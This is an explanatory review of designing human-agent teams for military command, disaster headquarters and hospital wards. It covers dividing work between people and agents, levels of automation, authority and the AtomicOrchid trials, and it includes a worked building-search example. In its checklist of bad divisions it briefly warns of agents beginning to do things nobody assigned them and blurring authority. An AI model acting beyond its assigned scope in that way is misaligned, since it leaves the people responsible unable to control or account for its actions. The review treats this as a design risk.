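# Human-centred AI and the design of human-agent teams in command, crisis management and healthcare

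## What a human-agent team is, and why these settings are hard

Human-agent teaming means having people and AI agents work together on one job, and is also the name of the research field that studies how to do this well. An *agent* here is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from its user. Interest in such teams has grown in military command, disaster response and hospital care, where mistakes can be fatal, largely because people in those jobs receive more information than they can read and have too little time to act on it.

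The officers on an air battle staff plan which aircraft go where. An agent working with them might read the reports on weather, fuel and enemy positions and draft several courses of action, the military term for worked-out options for achieving the commander's aim. The officers discard some drafts and repair others, and the commander picks one. Most experiments have used smaller teams. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes a simulated reconnaissance crew in which an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer had to trade information in flight to photograph their targets.

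A disaster headquarters has a more mixed team. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a National Academies expert committee for the US military, describes the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida. The response combined soldiers, local police, trained search dogs and drones, and people had to process the drones' output by hand after each flight. An agent in such a headquarters might sort the images and propose where to search next, while people decide where to send the crews.

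On a hospital ward, the agent may already control part of a patient's treatment. In one simulation that Hughes and Habli list, four people diagnosed patients and chose the treatment, while the AI suggested diagnoses and ran the ventilator by itself.

### What makes an agent a member of the team

A *human-agent team* is at least one person and one agent who depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. The definition rests mainly on *interdependence*, which means the ways in which team members need, or can use, each other's help to do a task. An infantry soldier relies on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the National Academies committee does not count these as teammates, because they have no interdependent part in the work and no understanding to share. The committee also does not count a group of people as a team if each person reports separately to a superior and receives separate orders.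 To be a member, an agent must be able to work interdependently and must have a degree of autonomy. The committee considers both whom the agent is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. For example, space hardware that puts itself into "safe mode" has high autonomy for that one act.

Interdependence also comes in kinds. Hughes and Habli borrow four from research on human teams:

- pooled, where members contribute separately without interacting;
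- sequential, where one must act before another can;
- reciprocal, where two members go back and forth;
- intensive, where everybody works on the problem at once.

An agent that reads a scan before a radiologist decides is in a sequential arrangement. The simulated ward team, with its ventilator, had an intensive arrangement.

Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments this way. The largest group, 18 studies, consisted of sequential pairs in which an AI recommended something and a person made the final decision. The person could usually have done the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the AI in those studies was more than a tool. In another seven studies, people and AI had interchangeable roles, so they did not meet the common requirement that each side contribute something unique. Applying the field's own definition strictly would therefore exclude 25 studies, or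 46 per cent.

That figure is less certain than it looks, because one author did all the coding and the search covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. It would have missed work on "human-autonomy teaming", the term NASA's researchers use. Even so, most of the experiments paired one person with one AI, and games were the most common domain, with ten papers, compared with five on disaster response and one on healthcare. A general finding about "human-AI teams" may therefore come from an experiment with a car-football video game, so the designer of a ward team should check which kind of team produced it before relying on it.

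### Human-centred AI and its two axes

Human-centred AI is an approach to design that tries to extend what people can do while leaving them in control. It grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In the 1950s Paul Fitts proposed a way to decide which air traffic control jobs suited people and which suited machines. Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, traces today's arguments about control back to that question. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Human-centred AI also grew out of Douglas Engelbart's 1962 programme for "augmenting" people with computers, which *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) treats as its direct ancestor.

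A ladder of automation levels assumes that giving the machine more control leaves the person with less. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers can drop this assumption. He put automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can be high on both. His clearest example is a pump that gives pain relief after surgery, for which he presented four designs.

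| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit over 1 to 4 hours prevent an overdose. | The patient squeezes the trigger, and sensors and machine learning set a dose to suit that patient and disease. The patient can find out why there is a limit, and a control centre monitors hundreds of pumps. |
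| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount. | The machine picks the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |

The machine-run pump at the lower right is flawed because body sensors do not measure how much pain somebody feels. The design at the upper right uses both the patient's knowledge of their own pain and data on safe dosing that the pump can hold and the patient lacks. This design is also a good example of interdependence, which is difficult to square with Shneiderman's views on teams.

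He makes exceptions to the upper right for airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, which have to act before a person could intervene. He places these at high automation and low human control, and asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring. He also marks regions of excessive automation and excessive human control at the edges. His example of too much automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, which is why aircraft have interlocks that prevent reverse thrust in the air.

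The scheme's weak point is that neither axis has a unit. Shneiderman himself calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, two engineers can rate the same system differently and both be right. His worked examples are also mostly lifts, cameras, thermostats and ovens, where one user has one settled purpose. Comes reviewed 101 articles on human-centred AI and concluded that the field as a whole likewise studies idealised situations and neglects time pressure, moral dilemmas and the shifting groups of people who respond to a real crisis. The scheme is a good argument that high control and high automation can coexist, but it is less useful for working out how twenty people in a headquarters should share the control.

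### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Shneiderman writes that "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks the word "teammate" pushes designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do differently, obscures who is responsible, and leads users to expect a companion nobody can deliver. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances". McCarthy (2024) reviews the dispute in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* and describes similar doubts that Groom and Nass raised in 2007. For them, a teammate shares mental models and a goal with the others, puts the group's needs above its own, sees interdependence as a good thing, knows and fulfils its role, and trusts and is trusted. They argued that machines could not qualify, mainly because they lacked robust mental models and self-awareness.

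The National Academies committee rejected Shneiderman's objection, but conceded that the AI of 2022 fell substantially short of an effective teammate. It pointed out that armed forces have long worked with birds and sea mammals, so a team member does not have to be human or equal to a human. It also argued that deciding who belongs to a team is separate from deciding who commands whom. The committee added that the need for coordination rises as a machine becomes more capable, and that decades of research on human teams could help meet it. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) takes the same position, and adds that an AI teammate should never take control of the system away from a person.

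Part of this disagreement is about a word. Both sides want people in charge, and the committee, like Shneiderman, warns against giving machines human-like features. But they expect different things to go wrong, so they disagree about what to build.

Proponents of AI as a tool expect that a conversational partner with "shared goals" will leave nobody clearly accountable, and that people will either follow it without checking or refuse to use it. They recommend a predictable device with visible controls and a record of what happened. Shneiderman proposes that the user preview an action, select and start it, and then manage its execution.

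Those who favour treating agents as team members expect a different failure. An agent that only responds to commands leaves all the coordination to people who are already busy, so work slows down or fails wherever tasks depend on each other. On this view, designers should build agents that offer information before anyone asks, back up other team members and train alongside them.

Experiments by Demir, McNeese, Cooke and colleagues, which the National Academies committee describes, provide some evidence on this second prediction. One member of a three-member drone crew was synthetic. It could communicate in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what the others needed to know. They had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets, and after a while the people picked up the synthetic member's habits and coordination broke down across the crew. The missing team skill did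 damage, as the team side would predict. A defender of tools could answer that a shared display would have given the crew the same facts without their having to ask, and the experiments do not rule that out. Conversely, the committee reports that a synthetic member that modelled good coordination could subtly coach the others, and that this kind of coaching improved teamwork in mock resuscitations.

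A third group of researchers drops both words and speaks of "joint activity", an idea that goes back to David Woods in 1985. They judge a design by measuring how the people and machines perform as a whole. McCarthy agrees with them about what to measure but keeps "teammate" as a guide to design, partly because people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines. If he is right, calling the agent a supertool will not by itself stop a tired nurse or staff officer from treating it as a colleague.

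For a designer, the argument comes down to whether anyone would be held up if the agent stayed silent until asked, which can be checked. If nobody would be, the rules for good tools are probably enough. Otherwise, the design has to deal with coordination, whatever the agent is called.

### What the three settings share, and where they differ

Time is short in all three settings. Comes cites research showing that time pressure leads decision-makers to overlook information, discard it or fail to act on it. The information is also uncertain, and in a large crisis people may not even agree on what the problem is. Harm is often irreversible, as when a bomb is dropped or a patient is given a lethal dose.

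The law holds people responsible. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical papers, argues that people must keep the final decision in healthcare and aviation, both for ethical and legal reasons and because agents handle unfamiliar inputs and unspoken context badly. Hughes and Habli point out that regulators oversee the clinician and the medical device separately, and that it is less clear how they should oversee the two working as a team.

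The differences matter just as much when someone wants to carry a result from one setting to another. In broad terms they look like this:

| | Air battle staff | Disaster headquarters | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tempo** | Seconds in air defence, hours or days in planning | Hours at first, then days and weeks | Minutes in an emergency, often longer for a diagnosis |
| **Adversary** | Yes, and it tries to deceive both people and agent | Usually none | Usually none |
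| **When the truth is known** | Late, and sometimes never | In patches, as crews reach each site | Often within hours or days, from tests and the patient's progress |
| **Membership** | A standing staff with ranks | Agencies that may never have worked together | Trained professionals who change with the shift |

Shneiderman notes that a doctor may have time to think over a recommendation, consult a colleague or investigate further, while military systems often allow no such pause. A ward team can also compare last week's suggestions with the laboratory results and learn when the agent tends to be wrong, but a battle staff may never find out whether the agent identified the target correctly, and so learns much less from experience. An adversary makes this worse, because an agent that did well in every test can fail when somebody sets out to fool it. In disaster headquarters, the designer cannot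 know beforehand who will be on the team. The National Academies committee found that research on teams had mostly looked at short-lived groups with fixed structures, working in one place.

### Terms for what goes on in the team

Accounts of these teams often use a few terms from human factors. *Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Team members have a *shared mental model* when they understand the task, the equipment and each other in compatible ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Complacency* is watching a machine less closely than the risk warrants because it has usually worked. A person is *in the loop* if the agent needs that person's approval for each action, and *on the loop* if the agent acts by itself while the person watches and can step in.

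### When the agent plans and acts for hours

Much of the older research assumed an agent with one bounded job, such as labelling an image or planning a route. An agent built on a large language model can draw up its own plan, use other software to carry it out, and revise it along the way, sometimes for hours. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that this creates three kinds of uncertainty for the team. The course of action takes shape only while the agent is working, so an officer who approved the goal has not approved the steps. The agent's reports are fluent whether or not good evidence supports them. And an update to the model, its instructions, its memory or its access to tools can change how the agent behaves from one shift to the next, leaving the team's shared mental model out of date. The paper presents no new data, but the last point at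 least is hard to dispute, since vendors do update their models.

Asking a person to approve every step is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that people usually specify the result they want far more clearly than the authority they are delegating. Repeated requests for approval then become a burden, and referring a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge it. All three may be missing on a night shift or in the first hours after an earthquake.

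## Dividing the work between people and agents

Function allocation means deciding which team member does which work. Designers do it early because the screens, the training and the chain of command depend on the result. They study how people do the work now, list its tasks and decisions, note who could do each one and who could help, and then choose a division. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes much the same sequence for readers without a background in human factors, and ends with a check on the risks of the chosen division. Designers can be tempted to start instead with a machine that does something well and then look for work to give it.

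### The Fitts list

The best-known way of choosing comes from a study of air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared what people and the machines of the day did well:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
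| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

An engineer who takes the list literally gives each function to whichever side is better at it. Several entries have aged badly, since software now recognises many patterns and stores more than any person can. Fitts and colleagues expected something like this, and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. But updating the entries would not fix the method, because it assumes that a task can move from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work as it was. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA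 or Abracadabra?*, argued that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. (The first half of their title stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".)

If an agent takes over the settings of a ventilator, the nurse no longer turns the dials but has to watch what the agent does, make sure it has the latest blood results and explain its choices to the doctor. This monitoring and coordination was not on the list of tasks to be divided.

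People are also bad at monitoring. Fitts and colleagues wrote that people on a long, quiet watch grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic just before it. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead. Railways already worked roughly this way, with people keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment mainly responsible for preventing collisions.

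Fitts and colleagues also gave a good example of work that a list of abilities would miss. Air traffic centres had installed new flight-tracking boards, and most had arranged them so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistant could therefore help less and learned less of the controller's job by watching. The researchers thought the aviation authority might soon have to open special schools as a result.

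*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a harsher criticism, that this style of engineering set out to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them. In 1962 Fitts called his own list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading". His judgement seems too severe, because someone who has to specify a system needs to know whether a machine can do a given task at all. Dekker and Woods would ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together", which doesn't answer that question. A comparison of abilities is useful for noting who could do each task, but a poor way to make the final choice.

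### Studying the work as people do it

The National Academies committee tells designers to begin with the "context of use": who the users are, what they do, how people and machines share the work, which situations can arise and what surrounds the system. It recommends watching and interviewing the people who do the job. One of its examples is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists in the developers' controlled tests, but only fieldwork showed that it was unusable in clinics in Thailand.

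For emergency management, Kates and Martuscello recommend breaking each workflow into its components to find the bottlenecks and the tasks that suit AI. This makes it easy to lose sight of how the parts connect, so the designer should record what triggers each task, what information it needs and from whom, how soon somebody needs the result, and who would notice a mistake. Decisions need their own entries, because people often make them without thinking of them as tasks. For example, a disaster headquarters will plan to search a sector, but may never write down who decides that the search is finished.

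Some tasks exist only because of the agent. The National Academies committee calls machine-learning systems brittle, meaning that they can fail on data only slightly different from their training data. People may therefore take on new functions, such as watching for signs that an adversary is deceiving the agent. Kates and Martuscello add that many of the most robust systems need a network connection to a remote data centre, and that emergency managers must remain able to do the work by hand or some other way. The network may well be down after an earthquake, so the list of tasks should include carrying on without the agent and name someone responsible for it.

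The designer now has enough information to divide the work, and should draw up several alternatives. According to *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), Roth and colleagues concluded in 2019 that function allocation is fundamentally about exploring alternatives and their trade-offs. In breast screening, for instance, AI can replace one of two radiologists or sort the scans before either reads them. The alternatives should also cover how the people divide the work among themselves, which is easy to overlook when the agent is new.

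### Four stages, each with its own level

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave designers a finer vocabulary for these alternatives in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Sheridan's ten-level scale rated a task as a whole, whereas the new model splits it into four stages:

- gathering information, such as collecting drone images and crews' reports;
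- analysing it, such as estimating which buildings are likely to contain survivors;
- deciding, such as choosing the building to search next;
- acting, such as sending the order to a crew.

Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. One agent might sort every image and map the damage by itself while people choose where to go. Another might leave people to study the images, then dispatch crews automatically once someone marks a building. A single overall level of automation would not show this difference.

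The designer first sets the levels of automation based on their probable effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The designer then revises the levels based on how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Parasuraman and colleagues were more cautious about automating high-risk decisions than about automating the information gathering and analysis that precede them.

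*Designing by Degree* combines levels of automation with team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how members share a job, to help designers vary the automation as conditions change. Someone then needs the authority to hand over control and take it back.

### What happens when the automation fails

The most important choice may be whether the agent takes any part in deciding. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), combined the results of 18 experiments to compare designs by "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes on a later stage of the task or does more of the work within a stage. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also reduced people's situation awareness, and they did worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once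 the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

A plausible explanation is that people understand the situation better when the machine stops if they have been working out their own answers from a good analysis rather than approving the machine's answers. Recommending an action counts as helping to select it, so the AI advisers in Hughes and Habli's largest group of studies already fall into the riskier category. The meta-analysis summarised its results by statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how much performance would drop in a ward or a headquarters.

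Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off applies to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that they did not find it among professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator, a far more realistic setting than most laboratory tasks. Before that experiment, in a response to the researcher David Kaber, they had agreed that models of stages and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and had welcomed models that include teamwork and trust.

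Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation chosen and to how the experiment measured situation awareness. It also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show one side of the trade-off, and it may have had too little statistical power to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings fit the predicted pattern.

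Those are serious objections, and failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Even so, a hospital team, with its training, procedures and colleagues, is more like a control-room crew than a student doing a laboratory task, so the effects may be weaker there than in the laboratory. It is still safer to expect worse failures once the agent starts making choices, and to test how the team copes when the agent is switched off or made to give wrong answers in a realistic simulation.

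### Coactive design

Stages and levels describe how far a machine takes over a task, but they hardly cover how people and machines might help each other with it. Matthew Johnson and colleagues started from this gap in *Coactive Design* (2014), a method built around interdependence. They distinguish help a team member needs to do the task from help that only makes the result better or quicker. Designers can easily leave out the second kind, because the task gets done without it.

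The method has three requirements:

- *Observability*: members can see what they need to about each other's status, and about what the others know of the task and the surroundings.
- *Predictability*: they can foresee each other's actions well enough to rely on them when planning their own.
- *Directability*: they can influence what the others do, and can take direction in turn.

For the ventilator, observability would mean that the nurse can see the current setting and why it last changed. Predictability might mean a guarantee that the agent will never change the setting by more than a stated amount without warning. Directability would let the nurse tell the agent to hold the current setting.

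The designer fills in an interdependence table to find out where these are needed. For each subtask, the table records whether each team member could do it alone, could do it but not reliably, could do it only with help, or could not do it. It also records whether each of the other members could help, and whether that help is essential or would only make the work more reliable or efficient.

Johnson's team used the method and came first in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, in which 26 teams from eight countries operated simulated disaster-response robots. The result is encouraging, but the competition did not isolate the effect of the method, because the teams differed in many other ways. Verhagen (2025) observes that machines still lack the knowledge, skills and strategies to manage interdependence with people effectively. Designers should therefore test whether an agent can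 give the help that the table assigns to it.

### A building search, worked through

In an invented case, an earthquake has damaged a three-storey office block, and two rescuers, Ana and Ben, have to search it. Ana leads and is trained to judge damaged structures. A small drone with a lamp, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera can fly indoors by itself. A planning agent on a tablet stores the floor plans, maintains the map and proposes a search order. The radio link is poor behind concrete.

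| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can assist | What information must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose the order of rooms** | The planning agent, unreliably if its plans are old. Ana, more slowly. | The drone films blocked corridors. Ben asks people outside who is missing and where they sat. | To the agent: blockages and missing people. To Ana: the proposed order, the reasons and the date of the plans. |
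| **Judge whether a floor will hold** | Ana. Ben, less reliably. | The drone films cracks from the far side. The agent marks load-bearing walls. | To Ana: images with their locations. From Ana to everyone: which areas are closed. |
| **Look into rooms nobody can enter** | The drone, with help, because it cannot open doors. | Ana or Ben forces a door or clears a gap. The agent supplies a route. | From the drone: its position, battery and next room. To the drone: go, hold or look again. |
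| **Detect a person** | The drone, unreliably, because rubble hides body heat. Ana and Ben, by calling and listening at close range. | The drone lands so that the rescuers can hear. The agent compares sightings. | From the drone: image, place and time. From the rescuers: when to be quiet and when to resume. |
| **Confirm a sighting** | Ana or Ben. | The drone lights the spot. The agent proposes a way in. | From the drone: exact position and any movement. From the rescuer: confirmed, false or unsure. |
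| **Free the person and carry them out** | Ana and Ben together. Neither can do it alone. | The drone checks the way out. The agent requests a stretcher crew. | To the rescuers: any new blockage. From the rescuers: injuries and the help they need. |
| **Record what the team has searched** | The agent, if reports reach it. Ana or Ben, with chalk on the door. | The drone photographs the chalk marks. | From each searcher: room, time, and whether they searched it or only looked in. |
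| **Order everyone out** | Ana, or Ben if he cannot reach her. | The drone watches the walls for movement. The agent tracks the time and passes on aftershock warnings. | To both rescuers at once: the alarm. From each of them: a reply and a position. |

In five of the eight rows, either only people or only a machine can do the job. The remaining choices are who sets the order of the rooms, who detects survivors and who keeps the record. One division gives all three jobs to the machines. The agent sets the order, the drone flies ahead, and Ana and Ben go only where the drone has seen somebody. This is quick, but the drone can easily miss a survivor under rubble, and the room is then recorded as searched. The rescuers also spend much of their time waiting for an alert.

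In a more mixed division, Ana sets the search order after seeing the agent's proposal. The rescuers search the rooms they can enter and the drone takes the others, landing whenever the rescuers need to listen. The agent records which rooms have been searched and which have only been looked into, and the rescuers also chalk the doors. This is slower but would probably miss fewer people, and if the radio link failed, Ana and Ben would still know which rooms were finished. It seems the better choice for this building. If fire were spreading through a much larger one, the drone's speed might justify missing more survivors.

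Both rescuers appear in every row of the table, which may add flexibility but could also leave two people in a dangerous building answering the drone, the agent and each other at the same time. Choosing who performs each task does not solve this problem. Two rules from Fitts and colleagues help here, which are to share the load fairly and to let the best-informed person decide, close to where the information comes from. Ben could therefore take all messages from the drone and the agent, leaving Ana free to judge the floors and order everyone out.

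Both the drone and the rescuers can detect people, but the drone's noise interferes with the rescuers' listening. Comparing their abilities would not reveal that the drone sometimes needs to land. Someone has to be able to direct it to land, and the specification has to include this requirement before anyone buys the drone.

### Trying a division before building it

A table doesn't show what happens when a message fails to arrive or doesn't make sense. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to examine such failures using only a diagram. The analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes and marks every point where something passes between them. At each point, the analyst adapts a general set of possible failures to the specific job, then traces their causes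 and effects.

Some of the questions concern the person, who may use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The others concern the machine:

- How often is its output acceptable, and do its mistakes have a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same response?
- Can a small change in the input greatly change the output?
- Does it report how sure it is?
- Does it degrade gently near the limits of its design, or collapse?

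Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary AI that recommends landing orders to an air traffic controller. The idea came from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. One possible failure is that the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop reading the recommendations, or may follow them without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues trace this failure back to two possible causes: unusual data near the limits of the design, and a landing order that keeps changing with small changes in the input. They do not test whether their method finds more risks than others do, but it takes little effort to try.

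In the building search, small camera movements might make the drone alternate between "person" and "no person". After two wasted climbs, Ben would probably stop responding. The designer could have the drone report a sighting only after it detects a person in several images, though this would cause a short delay.

Simulation can explore effects that a diagram cannot, such as delays that build up across an organisation. *What to Automate, When, and Why?* (Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of an agent-based model of crisis management. In this kind of model, an "agent" is any simulated member, human or machine, that follows its own rules, and the modeller observes how the group behaves as a result. The simulated organisation repeats a loop of sensing, analysing, sharing and deciding. Automating one stage changes how long information takes to arrive, how reliable it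 is and how much members trust it, which then affects the next stage.

Dert and colleagues ran a minimal version of the model as a proof of concept. Performance depended on how much they automated, how far ahead the forecasts extended and how they set up trust between members. A headquarters could use such a model to compare an agent that only analyses reports with one that also proposes decisions. If people distrust the agent's faster analysis, for example, rechecking all of it may take up most of the time saved. The model is meant as a starting point for exploring such questions, including shifts in authority and the trade-off between performance and meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires that a system's actions respond to human reasons and can be traced to people who understood and could change them.

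A related simulation, *An Agent-based Exploration of Information Sharing for Adaptation in Crisis Response*, examines the effects of communication delays. Delays between levels of the hierarchy slowed decisions. More surprisingly, delays between members on the same level made the organisation add to its hierarchy earlier. An agent that holds up messages between colleagues might therefore lead to an unplanned layer of management.

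*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) uses system dynamics, a method that simulates feedback between quantities over time. In its model, the AI's autonomy keeps changing with the mission's needs and the person's preferences, and people and AI state how confident they are before deciding jointly. The paper reports that the model is effective, but this result comes from a simulation that rests on assumptions about how people respond. The same caution applies to the crisis models. They are good for comparing divisions of work and finding odd side effects, but they cannot predict how well a particular headquarters will perform.

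### Signs of a bad division

A designer can look for most of these on paper, and for the rest in a simulation or an early trial:

- Somebody's main job is now to watch the agent, and nothing happens for long stretches.
- The person who must take over in an emergency has not been following the situation.
- The busiest member appears as a helper in most rows of the table.
- Feeding and checking the agent takes about as long as the task used to.
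- The agent decides something while a person nearby has better information and no way to pass it on.
- Nobody could continue if the network failed, or the people who could are losing the skill through lack of practice.
- People accept everything the agent proposes, or have stopped reading it.
- Two members each assume that the other is checking. This is easy to miss, because nothing looks wrong until both have let the same mistake through.
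- The agent has begun to do things that nobody gave it to do. Lou and colleagues warn that agents with open-ended plans can leave a team unsure who has authority, so the designer should go back to the table whenever the agent's abilities or access change.

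## Deciding who has authority and how control changes hands

Once the designer has divided the work, someone must settle who may decide what, and whether that can change during the work. In the building search, Ana chooses the order of the rooms after seeing the planning agent's proposal. Someone must also settle whether the drone may move on to the next room without asking her, and what it should do if she is crawling under a beam when it asks. *Adjustable autonomy* means that an agent's freedom to act can change during the job.

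### Four ways to set authority

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every step. In a flood headquarters, for example, a coordinator would read each crew movement proposed by planning software before it went out. The coordinator may know that a crew is exhausted or a road is blocked, while the software often lacks this information. But crews have to wait whenever the coordinator is busy, and a coordinator who has just approved forty sensible proposals will probably look less closely at the next one.

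If the agent sends the orders itself while a person supervises and can veto them, nobody has to wait. But the veto is of little use unless the supervisor can spot a bad order, understand what is wrong with it and reach the crew before they act on it.

A third option is to let the agent act freely within set limits and make it ask a person about everything else. For example, it might redirect supply trucks by itself but ask before redirecting ambulances. This saves people's attention for unusual cases, if the agent can recognise them. The limits also depend on what whoever set them foresaw. A rule against using closed roads doesn't help if nobody has reported the closure.

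Finally, authority can shift with workload and urgency. A headquarters that has time to approve everything at 3 a.m. may have none by 8 a.m. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend giving urgent and complex matters to people and routine ones to the agent. They cite a 2010 experiment by De Greef and colleagues in which this approach greatly improved efficiency in a realistic command-and-control setting. But control tends to change hands when people are least able to keep track of it. Stress narrows their attention and makes them cling to their first choice, and two team members can each believe that the other is in charge. Monitoring everyone's workload to decide when to shift authority may also intrude on their privacy.

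### The AtomicOrchid trials

Researchers at the universities of Nottingham and Southampton tried two of these arrangements in a game called AtomicOrchid (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017, *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*). For 30 minutes, players ran around a university campus carrying virtual targets, such as casualties and fuel, to safety while a virtual radioactive cloud spread. Each target required a particular pair of roles. For example, only a soldier and a transporter together could move fuel. Two more players sat in a headquarters and were the only ones who could see the whole cloud.

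A planning agent chose which responders should pair up and which target each pair should fetch, based on their positions and health and a forecast of the cloud. In the first trial, the agent sent assignments straight to the responders' phones. Headquarters was on the loop, able to watch and send text messages. In the second trial, headquarters was in the loop. It requested a plan from the agent, edited it if necessary and approved it before the responders saw it.

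In the trials reported in *A Disaster Response System Based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn et al., 2016), each trial had two sessions with eight responders and two headquarters players. Across the trials, 40 people took part. Most were students, and the headquarters players were university researchers.

| | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Assignments the responders received** | 51 | 39 |
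| **Accepted** | 24 | 30 |
| **Rejected** | 11 | 1 |
| **No reply from one or both responders** | 16 | 8 |
| **Completed** | 21 | 28 |
| **Share of all targets rescued** | 71.8% | 70% |

In the first trial, responders' willingness to obey the agent depended heavily on what an assignment required them to give up. They followed 21 of the 23 assignments that gave an existing pair a new target after it had finished the last one. They followed half of the assignments to change partners between tasks, 22 per cent of the assignments that interrupted a task, and one of the 17 assignments to join somebody far away. The agent minimised walking distance and had no information about people's dislike of abandoning a partner halfway to a casualty. Each rejection also made it replan for everybody, so other teams' orders could change for no reason they could see.

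Headquarters could do little about this. It sent 147 messages, of which 16 told people whom to join or where to go, and the responders acted on five of those. The headquarters players said afterwards that they felt they were supporting the agent rather than taking control.

In the second trial, headquarters had a proper editing screen. Headquarters passed 34 of the agent's 45 proposals unchanged, altered the other 11 and added five assignments of its own. At one point the agent proposed redirecting a pair who were already on their way to a target, because they had not pressed "accept" and so appeared to be free. The headquarters player noticed, ticked a box to keep the old assignment and asked for a new plan, without the pair ever knowing.

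Human approval of the agent's plans did not always help, and it failed in both of the usual ways within an hour of play. One player called the agent's opening plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud. Two responders "died" and the team completed only one of the three new assignments. At other times headquarters approved plans quickly and without discussion, which split up pairs unnecessarily.

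### How much the trials prove

Fischer and colleagues found the improvements in acceptance and completion statistically significant, but warned that changes to the interface and differences between the groups may have affected the comparison. The second version showed each task on the phone's map, which made partners and targets easier to find. Ramchurn and colleagues report that the planning algorithm had also changed. In pilot sessions that used the first interface throughout, players rejected eight plans from the old algorithm and none from the new one. The later phone app also displayed the deadline and an "are you sure?" prompt before it accepted a rejection.

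The way completion was counted also favours the second trial, because its rate of 28 out of 39 leaves out proposals that headquarters had already removed. Counting everything that the agent or headquarters drew up, the teams completed 28 of 50 assignments, which is still better than 21 of 51, but by a smaller margin. The significance test also treated the assignments as independent, although they all came from two games per arrangement.

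It is not even clear how to read the share of targets rescued. The first trial's 71.8 per cent matches 23 targets out of 32, whereas the second trial's teams rescued 28 out of 40. They therefore saved five more, but had more to choose from. (Ramchurn and colleagues give 20 targets for every session, which does not fit the first figure.)

The editing screen may have mattered more than the approval requirement. In the on-the-loop trial, headquarters had formal authority but could exercise it only through a chat channel. A fairer test would give both headquarters the same screen and vary only whether orders wait for approval. Until someone runs that test, the trials provide good reason to give the supervisor a quick way to change one assignment without redoing the whole plan, but weaker reason to require approval for every order.

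The game tested one part of HAC-ER, a prototype in which people and software also sorted reports from the public and sent drones to check them. In HAC-ER, a commander could redirect any drone by hand, and the algorithm rearranged the others around that choice. In laboratory studies, this combination worked better than planning by hand, particularly after drones dropped out, although some operators relied on the algorithm too much.

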